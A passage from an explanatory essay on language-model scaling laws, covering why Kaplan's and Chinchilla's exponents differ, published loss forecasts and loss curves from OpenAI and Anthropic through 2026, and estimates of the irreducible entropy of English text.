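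In Pearce and Song's fit to DeepMind's designs, a model with one million non-embedding parameters has nearly five million embedding parameters, while a model with one billion non-embedding parameters has only about 50 million. Between these two models, the total parameter count grows about 180-fold, but the non-embedding count grows 1,000-fold. Counting only non-embedding parameters therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does.

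Pearce and Song checked how much of the discrepancy this could explain, without training any models. They removed the embeddings from the counts in the Chinchilla formula and simulated 20 models across the range of sizes in the 2020 paper. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.78 with the corrected constants and as C^0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they fitted a power law with no irreducible loss to the same simulated runs, the loss fell as C^−0.069 or C^−0.066, compared with C^−0.057 in the 2020 paper before its correction for batch size. So if Chinchilla's law is true, Kaplan's team would have seen roughly the results they reported.

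They then trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The learning-rate schedule mattered much less. Replacing a single schedule per model with several, as DeepMind had done, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a decrease.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) did the experiment on a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs of models from 5 to 901 million parameters. It first copied the important features of the 2020 set-up, then corrected them one at a time on two text collections. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step.

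| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up in the 2020 set-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the best training run for many small models, so these models had to be trained on extra text to finish it. Once models were large enough not to need this extra text, the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly.

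In the last step, Porian and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the batch size and one setting of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Kaplan's team had used batches of about half a million tokens, so the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred updates. They knew this was a problem and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered the exponent from 0.88 in their raw results to the 0.73 they recommended. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the other two faults, they got 0.72.

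In the copied set-up, the best ratio of tokens to parameters on RefinedWeb ranged from 8 to 1,536 depending on the compute budget. With everything corrected, it stayed between 14 and 16. The runs in the final row of the table are also evidence against DeepMind's explanation, because they kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and still reproduced DeepMind's exponent. DeepMind was right to use decay, since it lowers the loss and helps more as compute grows, but it has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens.

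Pearce and Song agree with Porian's team that undercounting in small models was a major cause, but they treat it as the main one. They did not identify the warm-up, which accounts for about 0.1 of the exponent in Porian's results. Porian's evidence is stronger on this point because the runs used about 1,000 times more compute. However, the team tuned the optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They considered this unlikely, partly because the same settings worked on a text collection they had not used for tuning.

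All of these faults matter less as models grow. The output layer becomes a small share of the compute, and any fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run. The C^0.73 rule described small models trained in a particular way, and the limit came from extending it far beyond them. The crossing at 10,000 PF-days therefore resulted from a poor allocation of compute and a compute curve with no floor, and explaining it does not require the entropy of language or the length of the sequences.

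Context length was not among the three factors that Porian and colleagues corrected. Pearce and Song used a context of only 16 tokens, found about the same exponents as the two large studies, and reported that context length did not seem to affect the exponents. Their models were tiny, so this is not strong evidence, but it makes Jones's suggested cause for the limit less likely. A longer context could still lower the loss in other ways.

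### Where the new formula might fail

The refit's results hold despite errors in its data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper do not match the model designs listed beside them. A standard formula gives counts that differ from the reported ones by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. Refitting with any of three possible sets of counts left the constants nearly the same and the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

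They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number of parameters to every count skewed the results more, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally far more than those of large ones. Across the additions and subtractions they tried, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings causes a similar error, which helps explain why the 2020 counts skewed the results so much. This test reused DeepMind's runs, so it shows that the result does not depend on exact parameter counts but leaves open whether new runs at a larger scale would agree.

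Extrapolation is still uncertain even if the formula is right. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, the best model could have 2 trillion parameters and be trained on 8 trillion tokens, or have 650 billion parameters and be trained on 26 trillion tokens.

Some results also suggest that the formula is slightly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large runs. None of their runs went through the whole dataset more than once, so they do not directly test the formula on repeated text. Besiroglu's team had to leave out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high for reasons they could not determine.

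A formula can fit the runs used to make it very well and still predict others badly. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of text always grow in proportion, so the fit can't reliably separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to runs with a single ratio and tests them on runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla form accounted for 78% of the variation in the new losses and Kaplan's form for 50%. Some of the gap arose because the fitting program failed in 183 of 900 attempts with Kaplan's form, leaving two constants at their starting values.

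Other researchers have questioned the form of the equation. In the Chinchilla formula, the size and text terms are separate, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Kaplan's joint formula linked the two. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a similar link. On one collection of runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. For the farthest predictions, the two formulas had nearly equal errors when fitted to the full collection, but the new formula's error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's when they were fitted to a restricted selection of the runs. These results suggest that the terms are only approximately separate, though they do not identify a scale at which the Chinchilla law stops working.

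A theory that explained the exponents might identify one. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a theory for models limited only by data. It starts from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. Distant links are faint, so a model needs more data to detect them. As the dataset grows, the model can use text from further back, and its loss falls.

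If the reducible uncertainty falls with distance n as n^−γ and the links weaken as n^−β (a different β from the one in the Chinchilla formula), the theory predicts that the reducible loss falls with data as D^(−γ/2β). This closely matched the results of training on two small datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The prediction assumes that the context is much longer than the distance over which the model has learned to use text. With a shorter context, the context length limits how far the loss can fall. Cagnetta and colleagues have not tested the theory on datasets as large as DeepMind's, so Chinchilla's measured exponents remain unexplained.

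## What training runs beyond the limit have shown

DeepMind fitted its law to runs far below the limit of 10,000 PF-days, and developers have since trained models far beyond that limit. The newer models are better, but this is weak evidence about the law because developers also changed the data and the design. Testing the law properly requires forecasting a run's loss in advance from much smaller runs that used the same method, and few developers have published such a forecast.

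### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained a series of small models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss to the results. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its partial results, the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

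If GPT-4 took 230,000 PF-days, as Epoch AI estimates, the small models took at most 23 PF-days each, and the curve fitted to them stayed accurate up to 23 times the supposed limit of 10,000 PF-days. If the trend had broken near that limit, the forecast should have missed. This is the most direct published evidence against the 2020 limit, but it comes only from OpenAI, which gave compute as a fraction of GPT-4's and left out the total. The formula also included a floor, so its success supports a curve that bends gradually rather than the straight line of 2020.

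Meta published more detail about Llama 3 405B but forecast a different quantity, the best model size for a given compute budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta found the best size at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP by training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta then extrapolated 3,800-fold to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 44 times the limit. The forecast for that budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

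Meta did not train a model of another size on the same budget, so the run does not establish that 402 billion parameters was the best size. An error in the size would have raised the loss only slightly, since Meta found that the loss varies less near the best size as budgets grow. The company also forecast the model's score on a multiple-choice science test by predicting the loss on the correct answers and converting it into a score. The forecast was slightly too low. At least one kind of loss therefore remained predictable at this scale.

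A more open forecast came in 2026 from Marin, a project that develops language models in public. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10^23 FLOP, so it could not adjust the forecast afterwards. The finished model achieved a lower loss than predicted. It has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. The run used only about 12% of the compute at the 2020 limit, however, so it tests the forecasting method but does not show what happens beyond that limit.

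### The slowdown reported in 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger training runs were disappointing the companies running them. The Obsolete Newsletter collected the reports about OpenAI. According to The Information, employees who had used Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4, thought it was a much smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Orion was better than earlier models at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and said that training Orion on text written by older models made it too similar to those models.

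Google and Anthropic reportedly had similar problems. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited Bloomberg's reports that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. But The Obsolete Newsletter noted that his new company had far less money than its competitors and stood to gain if people believed that scale mattered less.

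These reports covered quality and delays, neither of which measures loss. The comparison with GPT-3 was also unfair because GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Orion probably used about ten times as much as GPT-4. A smaller improvement was to be expected even if the scaling law held exactly.

A delay can have other causes too. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training and scaled as expected. It said Anthropic kept the model to itself and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if most of a large model's ability could be transferred to a small one, there was little reason to sell the large one. SemiAnalysis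 published no loss figures either, so its claim is no easier to check than the reports it disputed.

In a Bloomberg passage reproduced by Willison (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. Sutskever argued in a December 2024 lecture that pretraining as people knew it would end because compute was growing and the stock of internet text was not. His argument is about the supply of data, so it could be true even if the scaling laws are perfectly accurate.

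OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that each 0.5 increase in the version number had represented roughly ten times the pretraining compute. In a discussion OpenAI published that April, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that test loss still scaled predictably but that data was becoming scarcer than compute.

OpenAI did not follow GPT-4.5 with a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could improve its models faster by using compute on later stages of training. The table shows how uneven the growth of training compute became.

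| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2020 limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 23 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 44 | Meta's figure |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | below 10^26 | below 116 | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | about 230 | Ten times GPT-4's |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 580 | Epoch AI's estimate |
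| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10^26 | below 116 | Anthropic's statement |

The figure for Grok 4 overstates its pretraining compute, since xAI indicated that about half went to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The other half would still be 290 times the limit. Willison (2025) quoted the note that contains Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the note, the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and future models would be much bigger.

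### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

For two years, people outside the companies argued about the slowdown without seeing a loss curve. Then, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. These losses, also called log-perplexities, were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4.

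Twelve days later Anthropic published its own series, by Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) described the loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, gives many of the individual values from both companies' charts.

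GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, 3.7% below GPT-4's. This settles part of the argument about Orion, because pretraining on a larger scale evidently still lowered the loss in early 2025, though better methods may account for some of the improvement. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's 2020 law predicts a fall of 11%, and the corrected Chinchilla constants predict about 1.5% at this scale. The comparison can't show which is right, because nobody fitted either law to OpenAI's code.

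The other models of that period barely improved on GPT-4. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi read OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anthropic's curve is also flat across Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, at 0.279.

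A company would see equal losses if it kept giving new training to the same pretrained model, or replaced it with one that was cheaper to run but no better at prediction. A series of ever larger runs that failed would be unlikely to produce equal losses. The one model in OpenAI's series that outsiders believe was much larger than GPT-4 did have a lower loss. OpenAI's pretraining results did slow down, but this seems to be due more to what the company chose to train than to any failure of the scaling law.

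After February 2026, the loss fell about seven times faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. An unreleased model from November, which was left out of the fit, reached 0.732.

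Anthropic's acceleration is less clear. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.02 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates to 9 November, has a loss of 0.237, so the rate among released models has barely changed since April. The rate doubles only if one includes an internal model from November with a loss of 0.225. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their values, because each company uses its own data and units, according to Kaplan's post as relayed in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

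### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Compute alone could not have produced OpenAI's fall in loss. If ten times the compute lowered the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-4.5's 0.876, then lowering it further to 0.761 at the same rate would take more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, or about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is hundreds of times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The actual requirement would be even higher, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

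Most of the fall must therefore have come from better data, designs or training methods, unless the measurements are wrong. In scaling-law terms, OpenAI moved to a lower curve rather than just further along the old one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the research.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation. Sam McCandlish, another lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress had become so important that total training compute was a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier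 without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Companies would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

Google and Meta have also made claims about pretraining, but without publishing comparable losses. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited better pretraining and better post-training (the stages that follow pretraining). He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". His statement contradicts the reports of a slowdown, but he gave no loss or compute figures, so it can't be used to test a scaling law.

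Meta made a more specific claim about Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. The company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and reported that its new pretraining method needed less than a tenth of the compute to match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses suggest the same kind of progress. It makes each unit of compute more productive, but it does not show how far the new curve extends before it flattens.

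Some of OpenAI's acceleration may be a measurement artefact. Thezvi reported that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspected that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI admitted the amount of held-out code was small. Thezvi doubted that this explained the fall.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens tends to raise the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress in 2024. The change could not explain the fall in 2026 if the later models share a tokenizer.

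The choice of test may matter more, because all the losses in OpenAI's chart are for code. A company that trained its models on more code would see a larger improvement on code than on ordinary prose. Pachocki warned that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on.

In the only comparison across companies so far, Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got 0.819, close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two values are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that others might have to report bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the raw text and so does not depend on the tokenizer.

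The lack of compute figures is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether the scaling law still holds. OpenAI and Anthropic plotted the loss against the date without giving the compute behind each point, and there are no independent compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Neither company published forecasts made before the runs, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. The charts show that the loss kept falling, but nobody outside the companies can calculate how much it fell with each tenfold increase in compute.

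Outside evaluators with access to the companies have not filled the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

### Capability can rise while the loss stands still

Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, but much of the progress since 2024 came from training after pretraining. The next table lists some of the published losses alongside scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

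| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

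From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which lets them use more computation on each question. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. Even among Anthropic's recent models the order is not always the same, since the internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a lower score. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public can use them, so the scores also favour Claude somewhat.)

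A rising capability index is therefore poor evidence that the pretraining law has held. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months, when capabilities also began to improve faster. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

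The timing at individual companies fits this explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist, who also wrote *the scaling inconsistency*, pointed out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. To nostalgebraist, this suggests that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would explain the faster progress without supposing that AI systems had already begun to accelerate their own development.

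A large improvement in prediction can also occur without an equally large improvement in capability scores. 机器之心 reported METR's finding that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

Pachocki thinks the loss still matters more than this suggests, because lower losses bring abilities that existing benchmarks do not measure. He says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Thezvi accepted the account but doubted that the lower loss was necessarily the cause, since everything else about the models was improving too. Isolating the effect of the loss would require giving the same later training to pretrained models with different losses, and neither company has published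 such an experiment.

Critics of scaling often want more from it than a lower loss. In early 2026, Marcus argued in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* that disappointing models from Meta and xAI were two enormously expensive failures of pure scaling. He cited no loss figures, and a model can disappoint its developers even if it reaches the loss they predicted.

Sutskever's later position also allows for continued gains. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was returning to research, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A few days later he explained that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. This later claim is compatible with OpenAI's losses for 2026, while his 2024 remark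 about a plateau is hard to reconcile with them.

Future losses may be harder to interpret. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to train past certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objected that this would give developers a reason to make the measured loss look worse, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

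Companies have also begun to slow down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its safety standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. If the published curves flatten in 2027, it may again be because of what the companies chose to train.

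## The floor set by the unpredictability of text

A model's loss curve must flatten as it nears the irreducible loss, even if the model keeps learning at a steady rate.

Suppose a story mentions a sister, and in stories like it her name is Anna half the time and Mary the other half. A perfect predictor gives each name a probability of 50% and has an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that gives Anna 60% and Mary 40% has an average loss of 0.714. More training can remove the extra 0.02 nats but not the 0.693, because the text so far does not determine her name.

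Every prediction has the same two parts:

loss = H(next token | visible context) + D(truth ‖ model).

H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor given the same context. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. H depends on how much text the context includes. If the sister's name appeared 5,000 tokens ago and the model's context holds only 1,024, the name is unpredictable.

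Henighan and colleagues interpreted the constant in each fitted curve as an estimate of the entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. This assumes that a large enough model of the same design, with unlimited text and compute, could reproduce the true probabilities exactly. Otherwise, part of the constant comes from the design's limitations rather than from the text.

If the divergence falls by a third with every tenfold increase in compute, its plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line that can continue indefinitely. The loss is the divergence plus a constant, so its plot on the same axes has to curve.

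### How much loss may be left to remove

The corrected Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues can be used to roughly estimate the loss at a given training budget. For a budget of C FLOP, the best model size under their formula is N = 0.12 × (C/6)^0.513 parameters, which leaves enough compute to train on D = C/(6N) tokens of text. The reducible loss is the sum of the losses from limited model size and limited text, and adding the floor of 1.817 nats gives the total loss.

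| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of text | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 53 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 0.175 | 1.992 |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4, estimated) | 450 billion | 7.5 trillion | 0.084 | 1.901 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, estimated) | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 0.047 | 1.864 |
| 10^29 | 35 trillion | 480 trillion | 0.018 | 1.836 |

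From the first row to the last, compute grows about 320,000-fold. The reducible loss falls by 90%, but the total loss falls by only 8%. The reducible loss follows its power law exactly throughout, but anyone watching only the total would think that progress had nearly stopped.

These rows are all extrapolations, because no run in DeepMind's experiments can have used more than about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The first row assumes more than six times that much compute, and the last assumes two million times as much. The floor's standard error of 0.03 nats is also larger than the reducible loss in the last row. The table shows what the formula implies, but it isn't reliable enough to predict the loss of a particular model.

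A small reducible loss can still matter. Between the second and third rows it falls by only 0.037 nats per token, but over a passage of 1,000 tokens that adds up to about 37 nats. The better model would give the whole passage a probability several quadrillion times higher.

Henighan's team found evidence for this in images. They took models trained to generate small images and trained them further to classify photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even for models so large that their generative loss had almost reached its floor. They concluded that the last few bits of loss above the floor may contain much of an image's meaning. Whether the same holds for text is an open question, but the result is a good reason not to assume that larger models stop becoming more useful when the loss curve flattens.

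### Why the fitted constant is a weak estimate of entropy

A floor in nats per token depends on what counts as a token. Henighan and colleagues fitted floors to the same collection of images at three resolutions, with one token for each colour value of each pixel. The floor was 3.12 nats per token at 8 × 8 pixels, 2.64 at 16 × 16 and 2.20 at 32 × 32. It fell because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more in a finer image, which makes them easier to predict. The floor for text similarly depends on the tokenizer.

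The method can also give different estimates of the same floor. For computer-generated mathematics problems harder than those in training, the trend with model size gave a floor of 0.28 nats and the trend with compute gave 0.14. The team suspected that weight decay, a training setting, had distorted the compute trend. That may be right, but someone with only one of the trends would have had no reason to doubt its estimate.

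A constant can also include losses unrelated to entropy. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how well several formulas predicted the loss of language models trained on more text. For five models of fixed size, from 17 million to about a billion parameters, adding a constant to a plain power law cut the prediction error by a factor of about 10 to 20. This is good evidence that such curves bend, but a model of fixed size also has a loss that more text can't remove. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a billion-parameter model would level off about 0.35 nats above the irreducible loss, and a curve fitted to that model alone could not separate this excess from the irreducible loss.

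Slow trends are harder to rule out. If 0.2 nats of the supposed floor were reducible but fell by only 2% with each tenfold increase in compute, they would shrink by about 0.01 nats over the 500-fold range of budgets in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments. Besiroglu's team could read each loss from DeepMind's chart only to within about 0.01 nats. A fit to those points would therefore treat nearly all of the 0.2 nats as irreducible.

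Correcting DeepMind's fit raised the floor by 0.124 nats, more than twice the reducible loss in the table's third row. GPT-3's loss on different text was already below the corrected floor, so calling the floor the entropy of language is an overstatement.

### Direct measurements of English

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text and calculating bounds from how often they were right. Later researchers got tighter bounds by asking people to bet on the letter. Shannon thought the uncertainty per letter stopped falling after about 100 letters of context. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a decline in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued, the uncertainty per letter would approach zero as the context grew, with no floor above zero.

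Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models of one to eight billion parameters. They gave the models 30,000 long passages from C4, a public collection of web pages, and recorded the loss at each position. At 100 characters, the results were within Shannon's bounds. But the loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the end of the measured range, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The researchers had trained the fourth model themselves, using at least 100 times less data.

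Shannon's plateau therefore came too early for web text. Wikipedia articles also kept getting easier to predict, but poetry seemed to really plateau, at a much higher loss. The researchers could not say whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models had seen less of it in training.

They also found evidence of long-range structure without using a model. In C4, knowing one character gives a little information about a character thousands of positions away, and the amount falls slowly, as the distance to the power −0.12. This could come from direct links between distant passages or from every page having a subject and a style, which a reader can identify more precisely with more text. In the second case, the loss would eventually level off at the unpredictability of words within a known subject and style. For text with no visible plateau, Scheibner and colleagues put that level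 at less than half a bit per character.

For comparison, the Chinchilla floor of 1.817 nats per token is 2.62 bits per token, or between 0.52 and 0.66 bits per character at four to five characters per token. At the 4.79 characters per token of one of the models, half a bit per character is 1.66 nats per token, which is lower than either value fitted to DeepMind's runs. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenizers differ. Training loss is also averaged over every position, including the start of a passage, where the model has little context, whereas the lowest values here come from positions thousands of characters into a passage.

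The measurements do not confirm Hilberg's idea either. The decline was much slower than he would have predicted from short contexts, and it was still going where the data end, so it could continue to zero or level off just below the last point. The safest conclusion is that nobody has yet seen a floor for ordinary English prose. The fitted values are probably too high for a predictor that can read a whole document.

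### Where the power law comes from, and when it would end

A theory that explains why the loss falls as a power law could also predict when the power law should end. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss falls with the number of training tokens, D, with an exponent of γ/2β. Here β describes how fast the links between tokens weaken with distance, and γ how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The 2 appears because random noise in the statistics of token pairs shrinks only as one over the square root of D, so the model can detect links up to a distance that grows as D^(1/2β).

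They measured γ as 0.325 for simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Doubling the distance over which a model can use text would therefore remove about 20% of the reducible uncertainty in the stories and 17% in the articles. The theory depends on the model learning to use nearby text well before distant text. Scheibner and colleagues saw this when they trained their own model. Its loss soon settled near its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones.

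In this account, the power law continues until either the usable distance reaches the context length or the links in the text stop weakening at the same rate. The floor is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from a simpler fact, Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank when words are ordered from most to least common. Under broad conditions, the number of distinct words in a text therefore grows as a power of the text's length, but more slowly than the length itself. Dębowski showed that the total entropy of the text then contains a similar term, and that the reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of training text.

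His main illustration is an artificial text in which each statement answers one yes-or-no question from an endless list. When a question first comes up, the reader can only guess the answer. After that, the answer is known, because the text never contradicts itself. Some questions come up far more often than others. If the number of distinct questions grows as the length of the text to the power 0.8, an exponent estimated from large collections of real text, the chance that the next question is new falls as the length to the power −0.2. The loss above the floor falls at the same rate. Because there is always another rare question, the loss never stops falling toward the floor, which is the uncertainty about which question will come next.

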